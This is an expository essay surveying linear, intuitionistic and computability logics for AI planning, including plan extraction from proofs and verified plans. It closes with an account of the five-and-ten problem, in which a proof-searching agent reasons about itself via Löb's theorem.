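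Proofs can describe more than a fixed sequence of steps. *A Resourceful Reframing of Behavior Trees* (2018) points out that linear proofs can represent both branching and recursive plans.

If the customer insists on a candy bar, the sequent D, !Try ⊢ C is unprovable, because however many times she tries, she may still be left with her dollar. Andersen, Bolander and Jensen (2013) distinguish a strong plan, which guarantees the goal whatever the outcomes, from a weak plan, which only makes the goal possible. The customer has only a weak plan for getting a candy bar. We can express this by replacing D ⊸ C ⊕ D with D ⊸ C & D, which lets her pick the outcome. The goal C is then provable, which means that she could get the candy bar with enough luck.

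### Games against Nature and identical objects

Kanovich and Vauzeilles (2007) showed in *Strong planning under uncertainty in domains with numerous but identical elements* that linear logic can represent both strong and weak planning for a robot whose actions have uncertain effects. They liken strong planning to a game, "Robot against Nature", in which the robot chooses an action, Nature chooses one of that action's possible effects, and the robot wins if it reaches one of the final situations.

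A strong plan is a winning strategy in this game, since it gives the robot a move for every choice Nature might make. The proof about the unreliable machine is such a strategy. Its uses of the ⊸ rule for Try and Buy are the customer's moves, and the two branches above line 5 are Nature's possible replies. The planner can treat Nature as an opponent, even though Nature has no aims, because a strong plan has to work even with the worst luck. ⊕ does not express probabilities, so the formula D ⊸ C ⊕ D is the same whether the machine fails once in a million attempts or almost every time. A planner needs more than ⊕ to weigh these risks.

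Finding a winning strategy can take exponential time, and large numbers of identical objects make the search harder. An abstract for the Penn Logic and Computation Seminar gives the example of a robot with k grips that must move N balls from one room to another, a typical task in planning competitions. Twenty balls can be distributed between two rooms in 1,048,576 ways if each ball has a name, but in only 21 ways if just the number in each room matters.

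Kanovich and Vauzeilles replace all the real balls with copies of one "generic" ball, b. In linear logic, P(b) ⊗ Q(b) can mean that one copy of b has property P and another has property Q, whereas P(b) ∧ Q(b) in classical logic means that the object b has both properties. The search space shrinks from exponential to polynomial size because the planner no longer considers the same plan again for each way of exchanging the balls.

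This resembles the saving from counting quarters instead of naming them, but it is harder because a ball can have several properties, whereas a quarter in Bert's problem was a single fact. According to the seminar abstract, P(b) ⊗ Q(b) can also mean that a single copy has both properties. Suppose a red ball is in the first room and a blue ball is in the second. The generic description is red(b) ⊗ first(b) ⊗ blue(b) ⊗ second(b), which equally describes a blue ball in the first room and a red ball in the second. A plan for fetching the red ball could then go to the wrong room. Kanovich and Vauzeilles therefore state a condition on the form of the problem description under which any solution for the generic ball translates directly into a solution for the real ones.

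Kortik and Saranli (2017) built a linear-logic planner that takes advantage of identical objects, such as robots in a swarm or parts in a factory, but it handles only actions whose outcomes are certain.

### Sentences as tasks

The plan for the unreliable machine works only if the customer can see what comes out. The ⊕ rule assumes this, since the agent may act differently in each branch. *A Formalism for Resource-Oriented Planning* (Japaridze, 1998) develops a logic whose formulas distinguish between a fact being settled and the agent being able to find it out.

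The dissertation summary *On resources and tasks* describes a logic in which a sentence expresses a task instead of being true or false. A resource is an agent that can carry out the task for someone else. In the paper's example, a computer that is off keeps the screen dark and accepts one command, "start". After that command it becomes a different resource, with a menu on the screen and a new set of commands. A conditional resource, A → B, will carry out B for its owner if the owner carries out A for it, as a car will travel if someone fills the tank.

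A sentence describes a kind of game in which a user gives commands and an agent carries them out, using any resources on the left of the arrow. The sentence is valid if the agent has a single strategy that succeeds whatever the user commands and whatever the world is like.

The simplest valid sentence is A → A. The agent has a resource that does A and must do A for the user. It passes each of the user's commands on to the resource and passes the resource's reports back, without needing to know what A is. This strategy fails for A → A ∧ A, because the user can give two separate series of commands and the agent has only one resource to pass them to. *A survey of computability logic* (2016) gives the example of a missile that can hit any one target the commander names. Two such tasks need two missiles. By contrast, A ∧ A → A is valid, since the agent can leave one resource idle. Japaridze's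 tasks therefore obey weakening but not contraction, and every principle of affine logic is valid for them.

*Computability Logic*, an introduction to the system that grew out of this work, uses chess to explain two kinds of "or". Chess here is a version of the game without draws, and ¬Chess is the same game with the sides swapped. In the parallel "or", written ∨, the agent plays on both boards and needs to win on only one. It can always win Chess ∨ ¬Chess by copying the opponent's moves from each board to the other, so the opponent in effect plays against himself. In the choice "or", written ⊔, the agent must choose one board at the start and win there, which requires skill at chess. The two correspond to ⅋ and ⊕ in linear logic, where excluded middle holds for ⅋ but not for ⊕.

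### What the agent must know before acting

Japaridze made two claims for his logic in planning. One is that it avoids the frame problem, but his example shows that this depends on how one divides up the world. In the example, a small computer has three memory locations that contain 2, 0 and 0. A command to a location replaces its content with the sum of the other two locations' contents, and the goal is to have 10 in the second location. Commands to the second, third, first and second locations, in that order, achieve this.

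In Japaridze's first description of the computer, a single resource accepts all the commands, and separate axioms state how the three locations respond. This description needs no frame axioms, but after every command the reasoner still has to work out that only one location has changed. In his second description, each location is a resource with its own command, so the reasoner needs to track only the location that received the command. *On resources and tasks* therefore claims to avoid the representational frame problem but only to alleviate the inferential one. The second description works because the locations are separate from one another, unlike a briefcase and its contents.

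The other claim concerns knowledge preconditions, the things an agent must know to carry out a plan. To open a safe, for instance, an agent must know which combination opens it, not just that one does. Logics of planning often express this with an operator for "the agent knows that". Japaridze argued that his logic does not need one, because a way of finding something out is a resource like any other.

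Spadoni (2025), in *The Fertile Steppe*, works through a case that we can use as a test. An agent has to fill an aircraft engine with safe oil. There are two oils, a and b, and it knows and has the following:

- An oil is safe exactly when it contains no acid.
- At least one of a and b is safe.
- A piece of litmus paper can test any one oil. As a formula, this is ⊓x(Acid(x) ⊔ ¬Acid(x)), where ⊓x means that the agent picks the oil and ⊔ means that the paper supplies the answer.
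- The agent can fill the engine once, with either oil.

The agent tests a. If a contains acid, b must be safe, so the agent fills the engine with b. Otherwise it uses a. Spadoni gives this strategy and a proof from which a program could extract it. The proof has two branches, one for each test result.

Removing the litmus paper tests whether the logic tracks what the agent knows. The agent then has to choose an oil without any information, and neither choice succeeds in every possible world. The task is therefore no longer valid, as it should be, even though Acid(a) ∨ ¬Acid(a) is still valid and a classical proof by cases would still show that one of the two oils would do. The number of available tests also affects validity. If there were three oils and only one was certain to be safe, a single piece of paper would not be enough, because a positive result for the first oil would leave two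 candidates.

So the claim holds for facts that the agent can learn by using a resource. It assumes, as Spadoni states explicitly, that the agent sees every answer the environment gives. Without an operator for knowledge, it is unclear how to state that Bert knows a safe's combination and Anna doesn't know whether he does. Japaridze's 1998 report claims only to handle "many aspects" of the problem. *Sequential operators in computability logic* (2007) reports the stronger claim that planning systems of this kind are "immune" to it, but the example supports only the weaker claim.

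The agent still counts as having carried out its task even if the litmus paper gives a wrong answer and acid gets into the engine, because it promised safe oil only on condition that its resources worked. *A survey of computability logic* gives the example of an agent who must kill a werewolf if someone gives him a silver bullet. If nobody does, he succeeds automatically, just as a conditional is vacuously true when its antecedent is false.

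### "Agent i brings it about that A"

Japaridze's formulas do not name the agents. In the philosophy of action, logicians use an operator for this purpose, E, where EᵢA means "agent i brings it about that A". Porello and Troquard (2015), in *Non-normal modalities in variants of Linear Logic*, list four principles that most classical versions share, and adapt each of them to linear logic:

| Principle | Classical version | Linear version |
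|---|---|---|
| What an agent brings about is the case | EᵢA → A | EᵢA ⊸ A |
| No agent brings about a tautology | ¬Eᵢ⊤ | if A is a theorem, EᵢA yields ⊥ |
| An agent who does two things does both together | EᵢA ∧ EᵢB → Eᵢ(A ∧ B) | EᵢA ⊗ EᵢB ⊸ Eᵢ(A ⊗ B), and the same with & for ⊗ |
| Equivalent descriptions are interchangeable | if A and B are equivalent, so are EᵢA and EᵢB | the same |

The second principle is there because an agent brings something about only if it might not have happened otherwise. For example, nobody brings it about that it is raining or not raining. Classical logic needs only one axiom for this, because all its theorems are equivalent to ⊤. Linear logic has theorems that are not equivalent to one another, so Porello and Troquard replace the axiom with a rule that covers each theorem separately. Their ⊥ is an ordinary atomic formula with no special rules, like the constant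 f in minimal logic, so a description that breaks the rule does not make everything provable.

The other classical principles still hold, but less follows from them. Classically, if an agent brings about A ∧ B, then A is the case. In the linear version, Eᵢ(A ⊗ B) yields A ⊗ B but not A alone, because there is no weakening rule to discard B. EᵢA also does not yield two copies of A.

Porello and Troquard apply the logic to tools, which they treat as a special kind of agent. A screwdriver s turns a loose screw (S) and a turning force (F) into a tightened screw (T), so its formula is Eₛ(S ⊗ F ⊸ T). Suppose that there is a loose screw and agent i supplies the force, EᵢF. The first principle gives F from EᵢF and gives S ⊗ F ⊸ T from the formula for the screwdriver. Combining S with F and applying the implication gives T:

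S, EᵢF, Eₛ(S ⊗ F ⊸ T) ⊢ T

With two screws and two people turning, one screwdriver is still not enough to prove T ⊗ T.

Formulas that combine the operator with & and ⊗ can state who must do what. In a rowing boat for one person, the same agent has to pull both oars, so the boat requires Eᵢ(R₁ ⊗ R₂) for some i, where R₁ and R₂ are the two strokes. If Anna pulls both oars, the third principle combines her strokes into one action and the boat moves, but no principle combines the strokes if Anna pulls one oar and Bert the other. A two-person saw requires two different agents i and j, written EᵢA ⊗ EⱼB. Porello and Troquard's language leaves out ⊕, so it cannot express that the screwdriver might slip.

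A real screwdriver can also tighten a second screw after the first. Allowing contraction for tools would make this provable, but the screwdriver would then last forever, and the search for proofs would become harder to control. Porello and Troquard instead give the tool a "warranty". They write its function as a choice, joined by &, between tightening one screw, tightening two in succession, and so on up to a maximum. The user picks the option that matches the number of screws. They can also describe repairs, such as a bench grinder that uses up a resource R to turn a worn screwdriver with at most 50 uses left into one with up to 7,000.

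The warranty formula works, but it is a cumbersome way to write a number. In the example of the 10,000-use screwdriver, the formula has one option for each number of screws up to 10,000, and each option contains one copy of S per screw. The full formula therefore contains about 50 million copies of S.

### Counting resources outside the formulas

A counter can represent the same warranty with the single number 10,000. Several logics for groups of agents take this approach. They build on alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a classical logic whose central formulas state that a team of agents has a strategy for reaching an outcome. In the resource-bounded versions, each action uses resources, and the formula specifies how much the team starts with. *Model checking coalitional games in shortage resource scenarios* (2013) describes the problem as deciding whether the team can achieve its goals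 with these resources, whatever the opposing team does.

For example, one formula might state that Anna and Bert, with three dollars between them, can ensure that they get lunch. Contraction is harmless in such a logic. A proof can use the whole formula twice without doubling the money, because the three dollars are a number in the model, not an assumption in the proof. Hölldobler and Schneeberger's planning language similarly kept classical logic by representing facts as terms.

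In the original resource-bounded ATL, actions can only consume resources. *Model-Checking for Resource-Bounded ATL with Production and Consumption of Resources* (2015) extends it to actions that produce them, such as refurbishing a screwdriver or recharging a battery, but checking a formula becomes much harder. *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018) gives simpler algorithms for cases in which one resource, such as time, can only decrease.

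Resource-bounded ATL is better suited than linear logic to questions about what agents can achieve against each other. In ATL, we can state that Anna and Bert have no such strategy by negating the formula about lunch, whereas linear logic has no formula that means "this sequent is unprovable". ATL can also express goals that never end, such as keeping a robot's battery charged forever. Porello and Troquard's operator describes what an agent actually does, not what it could do against opposition. *Logics of agency* (Porello and Troquard, 2018) lists a resource-sensitive version of Coalition Logic, a relative of ATL, as future work.

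Linear logic describes resources better than the resource-bounded logics, which work with a fixed list of kinds of resource and an amount of each. In linear logic, a resource can be a formula of any complexity, including a tool that turns one thing into another or a repair service that turns one tool into a better one. We can also combine formulas without a model of the whole situation, whereas checking an ATL formula requires a model that covers every state and every action of every agent. For example, if a motor turns the press of a button into a turning force, P ⊸ F, we can combine this formula with the one for the screwdriver to derive what the electric screwdriver does.

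The two approaches also treat missing information differently. Checking ATL formulas is undecidable if the agents see only part of the situation and remember everything they have seen, and the 2015 extension assumes that they see all of it. In such a model, the agent with the engine oil would see at once which oil contained acid. In Japaridze's logic, the agent has to use up the litmus paper to find out.

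## What does a constructive proof that a plan exists give the agent?

A constructive proof that a plan exists contains a particular plan, which the agent can carry out as long as it can observe whatever the plan requires it to check. We read the plans for the tower of blocks and the unreliable candy machine directly from their proofs. A classical proof may not allow this, because classical logic can prove "there is a plan that reaches the goal" even when the agent has no way to find out which plan that is.

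### The monkey, the bananas and the bomb

Manna and Waldinger (1986), in *How to Clear a Block*, treated planning as a kind of automated theorem proving. One problem from their work concerns a monkey with two boxes, a and b. One box contains bananas and the other a bomb, and the monkey doesn't know which is which. Suppose that it can open either box and that opening the wrong one is fatal. Classical logic proves that there is a plan for getting the bananas:

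1. Either the bananas are in a or they are not (excluded middle).
2. If they are in a, the plan "open a" gets them.
3. If they are not in a, they are in b, and the plan "open b" gets them.
4. So there is a plan that gets the bananas.

The conclusion is true, but the monkey cannot use it. For each box the bananas could be in, there is a plan that gets them, but no single plan works in both cases. Combining lines 2 and 3 gives "if the bananas are in a, open a; otherwise open b", which the monkey cannot follow because it cannot see which box they are in. The bomb is essential to the problem, because if the other box were empty, the monkey could open both.

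Formulas in the situation calculus can mention several situations at once, so a proof can also divide the cases by whether the monkey has the bananas in do(open(a), s), the situation that results from opening a in s. The plan is then to open a if opening a would yield the bananas. To follow it, the monkey would need to know the result of the action before deciding whether to perform it.

Line 1 isn't provable in intuitionistic logic, since the description proves neither that the bananas are in a nor that they are not. But the rest of the argument still works if the description contains the premise "the bananas are in a or the bananas are in b", because an intuitionistic proof can divide into cases on any "or" among its assumptions. On the constructive reading, such a premise comes with a label recording which side holds, but the monkey has no such label.

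To describe what the monkey knows, we have to use a weaker premise, such as "the bananas are not missing from both boxes". From this, we can prove in intuitionistic logic only that it is impossible for there to be no plan. A proof that there is a plan would have to contain one, but we can prove neither that "open a" works nor that "open b" works.

Linear logic requires the same care. If we describe the initial state with ⊕, as "bananas in a ⊕ bananas in b", the ⊕ rule gives the monkey a conditional plan. Such a plan was correct for the candy machine, where the customer sees what comes out, but here it again depends on a test that the monkey cannot perform. If box a has a window, "the bananas are in a or they are not" is a legitimate assumption even for an intuitionist, because the monkey can look through the window to check. The litmus paper played the same role in the engine oil problem.

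Manna and Waldinger's own system keeps classical reasoning. Their prover uses resolution, a classical proof method, and their plan theory is a variant of the situation calculus in which plans are explicit objects. This lets us reject any proof whose plan includes a test the agent cannot perform, so an agent can avoid useless existence proofs without giving up excluded middle. Whether we use this approach or constructive logic, someone has to decide which facts the agent can observe, and neither logic provides a way to correct a mistake in that decision.

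### Extracting a plan step by step

Lee and colleagues credit Cordell Green with first showing, in 1969, how constructive proof procedures could produce plans for robots. In *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis* (1978), Manna and Waldinger treated writing a program as proving a theorem, and they later adapted the method to plans. Under the correspondence between proofs and programs, each kind of step in the proof becomes a part of the plan.

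Their example is clearing a block. We add to the blocks world an action that takes a clear block off another block and puts it on the table. The theorem is that for every block x, there is a plan that leaves x clear. The proof is by induction on the number of blocks above x, so we may assume the theorem holds for any block with fewer blocks above it than x has.

1. The theorem begins "for every block x", so the plan is a procedure that takes a block as its input.
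2. Either x is clear or some block y is on x. The robot can see which, so this "or" becomes a test. In the second case the test also identifies y.
3. If x is clear, we have to name a plan that leaves it clear. The plan that does nothing will do, and this plan is the witness for "there is a plan".
4. If y is on x, then y has fewer blocks above it than x, so by assumption there is a plan that clears y. The witness is that plan followed by moving y to the table.

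Using the assumption in line 4 corresponds to the procedure calling itself:

- clear(x): if nothing is on x, stop. Otherwise, let y be the block on x, carry out clear(y), and then move y to the table.

If a is on b and b is on c, clear(c) calls clear(b), which calls clear(a), which does nothing. The robot then moves a to the table, and then b. The same procedure works for a tower of any height, whereas a plan without recursion has to name each block, so it gets longer as the tower grows.

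The procedure must stop because the tower is finite and each call concerns a block with fewer blocks above it. Forth and Waldinger (2009), in *Deductive Formation of Recursive Workflows*, use this form of induction for physical tasks in general and get termination automatically. They extracted one such plan from a proof by SNARK, an automated prover for classical first-order logic.

### Choosing what to prove by induction

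Line 4 has a gap because we have assumed that y will be clear after clear(y), but not that y will still be on x. Under this assumption, clear(y) could move y to the table and put another block on x, so x would not be clear at the end. *Deductive Planning with Inductive Loops* (Magnusson and Doherty, 2008) reports that Manna and Waldinger could not prove two conditions without a stronger induction hypothesis.

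We can close the gap by proving the stronger theorem that some plan clears x and leaves x and every block below it in place. Applied to y, this theorem guarantees that y is still on x after clear(y). Moving y to the table then clears x without disturbing x or any block below it, as the theorem requires. The extracted procedure is the same as before, but we now have a proof that it works.

Linear logic supplies part of the stronger theorem automatically. If the hypothesis about y mentions only the facts about the blocks above y, then the plan for clearing y does not use up on(y, x), so that fact remains unchanged, as on(b, c) did when we built the tower. But other goals need a stronger hypothesis. Cresswell, Smaill and Richardson (2000) found this in *Deductive synthesis of recursive plans in linear logic* when they wanted a plan for turning a tower upside down.

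Suppose the robot has put the top block of the tower on the table as the base of the new tower. The remaining blocks have to go on top of that block, but the hypothesis "any smaller tower can be turned upside down" only guarantees that they can form a separate tower on the table. The proof needs the more general claim that the robot can transfer any tower, upside down, onto any other. After moving the top block across, the robot faces the same problem with a shorter first tower and a taller second one. Magnusson and Doherty note that Cresswell and colleagues call this generalisation "amenable to automation", though it isn't clear whether they automated it.

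Magnusson and Doherty did automate one kind of strengthening, for plans that should never stop. In their example, a drone films three locations and must always have pictures of each that are at most 15 minutes old. If we assume only that the drone has met this goal so far, it might have to be back at one of the locations within a second, which leaves no time to fly there. Their prover therefore replaces the goal with a regular schedule, with a period of at most 900 seconds and a fixed time within each period for visiting each location. One rule proposes a schedule for each location, and another merges the three schedules so that the prover doesn't plan them separately and end up requiring the drone to be in two places at once.

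Induction then gives the loop. The proof for the start of the schedule provides the actions that get the drone into position, and the proof of the induction step provides the actions the drone repeats indefinitely. The method covers tasks that periodic action can accomplish, such as watering plants or making weekly backups. Magnusson and Doherty don't expect any method to cover everything, because no complete proof procedure for induction exists.

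### Plans from intuitionistic linear logic

An intuitionistic proof can still contain a bad plan if the actions use things up, such as a plan to buy two sweets with one dollar. Intuitionistic linear logic, which allows only one formula on the right of the turnstile, rules out such plans while keeping the correspondence between proofs and programs.

Cresswell and colleagues attached a plan to each rule of this logic, so that building a proof also builds a plan. They also added a recursively defined data type and its induction rule, which make recursive plans possible. Cresswell's thesis of the same title describes an implementation called Lino, which has separate modules for checking proofs, searching for them, extracting plans and partly executing the plans, and demonstrates it on several recursive planning problems. The form of a plan's loop depends on the induction rule, which the search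 algorithm does not choose, so the user or some other method has to choose it.

In *Planning as Deductive Synthesis in Intuitionistic Linear Logic* (2006), Lucas Dixon, Alan Smaill and Alan Bundy formalised the logic in Isabelle, a proof assistant in which a small core program checks every inference. Their planning algorithms are search strategies within Isabelle. A badly written strategy may therefore miss a plan or run for a long time, but any plan it finds will follow from the description.

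They could also constrain the search to find either contingent plans, which branch on what the agent observes, or conformant plans, which must work without any observation. If we describe the monkey's boxes with ⊕, there is no conformant plan, because no single sequence of actions works in both cases. If box a has a window, a contingent plan is enough.

Dixon, Smaill and Tsang (2009), in *Plans, Actions and Dialogue using Linear Logic*, extended the idea from finding plans to carrying them out. In their framework, an agent's actions can include speaking to another agent, so a plan may depend on the reply to a question. They implemented the framework and tried it on several case studies, aiming to make agents robust to unexpected events and failures. Using one logic for planning and execution makes it convenient to replan. If an action fails, the agent can put its current state on the left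 of the turnstile and look for a new proof. The robustness comes from this replanning, since the original proof covers only the outcomes in the description.

### Checking a plan from another program

In all of these systems the plan comes from the proof. Hill and colleagues reverse the order in *Proof-Carrying Plans*. An ordinary planner finds a plan, a script writes a proof that the plan works, and a third program checks the proof. The name comes from proof-carrying code, where a program arrives with a proof of its own safety, which the recipient checks before running the program instead of having to trust whoever wrote it. This is useful for plans because planners are complicated programs built for speed, and Hill and colleagues noted in 2020 that nobody had fully verified a mainstream one.

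The checker is Agda, a programming language whose type system can express detailed claims about what a program does. A statement in their logic has the form Γ ⊢ {P} ⇝ {Q} | f. It means that the plan f leads from state P to state Q, given the action descriptions Γ. The plan is a function and {P} ⇝ {Q} is its type, so Agda checks the plan by type-checking a program. Agda does no planning and only has to confirm that each step follows a rule, although it is not a small program.

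Hill and colleagues tested their verifier on plans for four standard planning problems: the blocks world, delivering packages (Logistics), taking pictures with satellites (Satellite) and transport with limited fuel (Mprime).

| Problem | Actions in the plan | Writing the proof | Checking the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 10 | 0.03 seconds | 10.33 seconds |
| Logistics | 24 | 0.07 seconds | 28.86 seconds |
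| Satellite | 9 | 0.03 seconds | 15.66 seconds |
| Mprime | 11 | 0.09 seconds | 42.02 seconds |

Checking took hundreds of times longer than writing, mainly because of facts that the actions leave unchanged. Each use of the frame rule carries one fact past one action, and the script applied the rule to every unaffected fact at every step. Of the 887 rule applications in the Logistics proof, 838 were uses of the frame rule, about 35 per action. The inferential part of the frame problem therefore recurs, even though this logic has a rule designed to deal with it. Hill and colleagues attribute this to their script, since most of these applications were redundant and the rest of the proof grew only in proportion to the plan.

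Agda can also translate a checked plan into a Haskell program or executable code. The compiled plans for the blocks world, Logistics and Satellite each ran in 0.02 seconds. Hill and colleagues suggest installing such code directly on robots, but they tested the plans on descriptions of the world.

The system is less expressive than intuitionistic linear logic. Its plans are sequences of actions without tests or loops, so it could not represent a plan that involves looking through the window. But its rules are close to PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, so a script can write the proofs. Proofs in linear logic tend to be more complicated, and Hill and colleagues remark that earlier linear approaches never became practical tools for the planning community.

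### What the proof assumes about the world

The checker does catch inconsistent actions. In the Logistics problem, driving a vehicle removes the fact that it is at its old location and adds the fact that it is at the new one. Driving a car from the museum to the museum therefore removes and adds the same fact. PDDL doesn't specify which happens first, so whether the car is at the museum afterwards depends on the planner, whereas Agda rejects the plan.

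A description can pass a consistency check and still be false. Suppose the monkey has its window and the plan "look in a; if the bananas are there, open a; otherwise open b". If both boxes contain bombs, the monkey sees no bananas in a and opens b. The proof was correct, but its premise that one box contained bananas was false.

Hill and colleagues make this assumption explicit in a theorem about their logic. They proved that carrying out a checked plan in any world that satisfies P produces a world that satisfies Q, provided that a "well-formed handler" performs the actions. A handler is a function that takes an action and a world and returns the resulting world. It is well-formed if the resulting world has all the effects in the action's description and keeps the other facts in the starting state. Agda can verify that a program that updates a list of facts is a well-formed handler. But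 when a robot carries out the plan, its motors and surroundings take the place of the handler, and a proof in Agda doesn't guarantee that the gripper will never drop a block.

Hill, Daggitt and colleagues (2021), in *Actions You Can Handle*, add checks during execution for properties that the planner cannot or should not deal with. In their example, a plan of three trips takes two customers and one empty taxi to new locations. The taxis share a fuel supply, each trip uses one unit, and the handler's type requires at least one unit before a trip can begin. The plan succeeds with three units, but with two the program stops before the last trip and reports which action failed and the state at that point.

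The program checks in the same way whether male and female drivers get a fair share of the trips. The basic version of PDDL has no practical way to express this condition, and most plans would satisfy it anyway, so including it in the search would slow the planner down for little benefit. If a trip would make the shares unfair, the program does not carry it out and returns a proof that they would be unfair.

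The fuel check can still be wrong, because it assumes that each trip uses one unit of fuel, and real consumption depends on the weather and on diversions. *Actions You Can Handle* suggests measuring the fuel as the taxis drive. The program would then guarantee that no taxi starts a trip without enough fuel according to the gauge, but it would no longer guarantee that the plan reaches its goal. The paper leaves open what the taxis should do after the program stops.

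## How does a classical agent that reasons about itself reach a bad decision?

An agent that chooses its actions by searching for proofs can decide badly even when its description of the world is true and complete and everything it proves is true. It may take $5 when it could have taken $10, because the world it reasons about includes the agent itself.

### The proof-searching agent

Vladimir Slepnev described such an agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). UDT stands for updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed for situations where the environment may depend on the agent's decision, for instance because someone has predicted it.

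In Slepnev's model the universe is a program, U, which runs the agent's program, A, and returns a number, the utility. "A = 10" means that the agent takes $10, and "U = 10" means that the utility is 10. P and Q stand for any statements. For a choice between $5 and $10, the two programs are:

- Universe: run A. If A takes $5, return 5. If A takes $10, return 10.
- Agent: for each action a, search for a proof of "A = a → U = u" for some number u. Then take the action with the highest u.

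The agent has the source code of both programs, including its own. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can describe programs and proofs by encoding them as numbers. Since a search for a proof that doesn't exist would never end, Slepnev gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that immediately determines whether PA proves a given statement.

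Newcomb's problem, Slepnev's own example, shows why an agent might prove theorems about its own output instead of simply trying out each action in a model of the world. One box contains $1,000. A second box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. The universe program U runs the agent A twice, once to fill the boxes and once to determine what the agent takes. If the agent varied its choice while holding the prediction fixed, it would take both boxes and get $1,000. But because "A" refers to both runs, PA proves from the code of U that taking only the second box yields $1,000,000.

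Benson-Tilsen (2014) concedes in *UDT with known search order* that if a universe responds only to the agent's action, one could evaluate every action correctly by replacing the agent with simpler programs. He studies the self-referring version to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction.

### Provability and Löb's theorem

The formula □P means "PA proves P". It is itself a statement of arithmetic, so PA can prove things about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists three derivability conditions, which Martin Löb formulated:

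- D1: If PA proves P, then PA proves □P.
- D2: PA proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- D3: PA proves □P → □□P.

D1 means that if PA proves P, then PA also proves that P is provable in PA. D2 means that PA proves that if P → Q and P are both provable in PA, then so is Q. D3 means that D1 is itself provable in PA.

Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P. So PA proves □P → P only for statements that it proves anyway. This is surprising, because □P → P seems to mean only that P is true if PA proves it, and everything PA proves is true. For instance, if P is "0 = 1", then □P → P amounts to "PA does not prove 0 = 1". If PA proved that, it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent PA therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The proof of Löb's theorem uses all three conditions and a sentence that refers to its own provability.

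Löb's theorem can make a prediction self-fulfilling for an agent that acts on what PA proves. Suppose PA can prove that a proof of P, "the agent takes $5", would cause the agent to take $5. Then □P → P is a theorem of PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent takes $5.

### The five-and-ten derivation

To get this result, we have to specify the order in which the agent tries possible utilities. Suppose that for $5 it first asks the oracle whether PA proves A = 5 → U = 5, and that for $10 it first asks whether PA proves A = 10 → U = 0. For each action, it stops at the first "yes". Benson-Tilsen's derivation is then as follows, with his concluding remark about soundness as line 10.

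| Line | Statement | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A = 5 → U = 5 | the source code of U |
| 2 | □(A = 5 → U = 5) | line 1 and D1 |
| 3 | The agent finds the proof of A = 5 → U = 5 | line 2 and knowledge of the search order |
| 4 | □(A = 5) → □(A = 5) | nothing, since every statement implies itself |
| 5 | □(A = 5) → □(A ≠ 10) | line 4, the fact that the agent takes only one action, D1 and D2 |
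| 6 | □(A = 5) → □(A = 10 → U = 0) | line 5, the vacuous conditional, D1 and D2 |
| 7 | □(A = 5) → the agent finds the proof of A = 10 → U = 0 | line 6 and knowledge of the search order |
| 8 | □(A = 5) → A = 5 | lines 3 and 7, and the agent's rule of taking the action with the highest u |
| 9 | A = 5 | line 8 and Löb's theorem |
| 10 | The agent really does take $5 | line 9 and the soundness of PA |

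Lines 1 to 9 are theorems of PA. We infer line 10 from outside PA, using the soundness of PA, which means that it proves only true statements.

The worthless conditional appears in line 6. PA proves A ≠ 10 → (A = 10 → U = 0), an instance of the pattern ¬P ⊢ P → Q. D1 puts this statement under a box, and D2 then lets us derive □(A = 10 → U = 0) from □(A ≠ 10). In line 8 the agent compares 5 with 0 and takes $5. Any number below 5 would have the same effect as 0.

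Every theorem in the table is true. "If the agent takes $10, it gets 0" is true because the agent doesn't take $10. PA also proves A = 10 → U = 10, the conditional we wanted the agent to use, but the agent stops searching before it finds that proof. The two conditionals are consistent, and together they imply only that the agent doesn't take $10, which is true.

Researchers call a conditional like A = 10 → U = 0 a spurious counterfactual. Experience won't correct it, because the agent takes $5, receives $5 as predicted, and never sees what taking $10 would have brought. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a spurious counterfactual can remove this feedback and, in proof-based reasoning, even helps make itself true.

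### Why PA does not also prove that the agent takes $10

If we exchange 5 and 10 throughout the derivation, line 1 becomes A = 10 → U = 10. This is just as true as the original, and PA can prove that it is provable. But line 3 must now state that the agent finds this proof, and the agent first checks whether PA proves A = 10 → U = 0. To show that the agent gets as far as U = 10, PA would have to prove that it does not prove A = 10 → U = 0. PA cannot prove this about any statement. An inconsistent PA would prove everything, so a proof that some statement is unprovable would also prove that PA is consistent.

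The original line 7 requires the agent to try 0 first for $10, but the exchanged line 3 requires it to try 10 first, and no search order does both. Benson-Tilsen notes that if both derivations worked, PA would prove both A = 5 and A = 10, a contradiction. An agent that tries 10 first for $10 immediately finds A = 10 → U = 10 and makes the right choice.

### Explosion, vacuous conditionals and Löb's theorem

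People often explain this failure by saying "a false statement implies anything", which covers two different things and leaves out a third. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) attributes the spurious conditionals to the "principle of explosion".

But PA's theorems include no contradiction, so the agent's decision doesn't depend on explosion. Like the conditionals about Anna in Rome, the conditional in line 6 can be proved just by refuting its antecedent, A = 10.

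A vacuous conditional can also mislead when Löb's theorem is not involved. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs "Low", where the possible outputs High, Medium and Low would earn 3, 2 and 1. A separate program uses PA to work out which output would be best. PA proves from the code that the first program does not output Medium, so PA also proves "if it outputs Medium, it earns 3". The evaluating program may therefore recommend Medium. The recommendation is not self-fulfilling, because the constant program ignores it.

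Löb's theorem can also lead agents to a good result, without any vacuous conditional. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) examines programs that play a game in which each can cooperate or defect. One of them, DupocBot, cooperates if it finds a sufficiently short proof that its opponent will cooperate. When it plays a copy of itself, a short proof that it cooperates would cause it to cooperate. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then shows that both copies cooperate if the limit is high enough.

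The five-and-ten problem depends on both a vacuous conditional and Löb's theorem. The conditional in line 6 gives the agent a bad reason to reject $10, but only on the supposition that PA proves A = 5. Löb's theorem removes that supposition in line 9.

### How the failure can arise by accident

The agent above has an oracle and a search order that seems contrived to be unhelpful. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2012) describes an agent that needs no oracle. A separate program, Q, gives the agent a proof, which the agent checks. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action.

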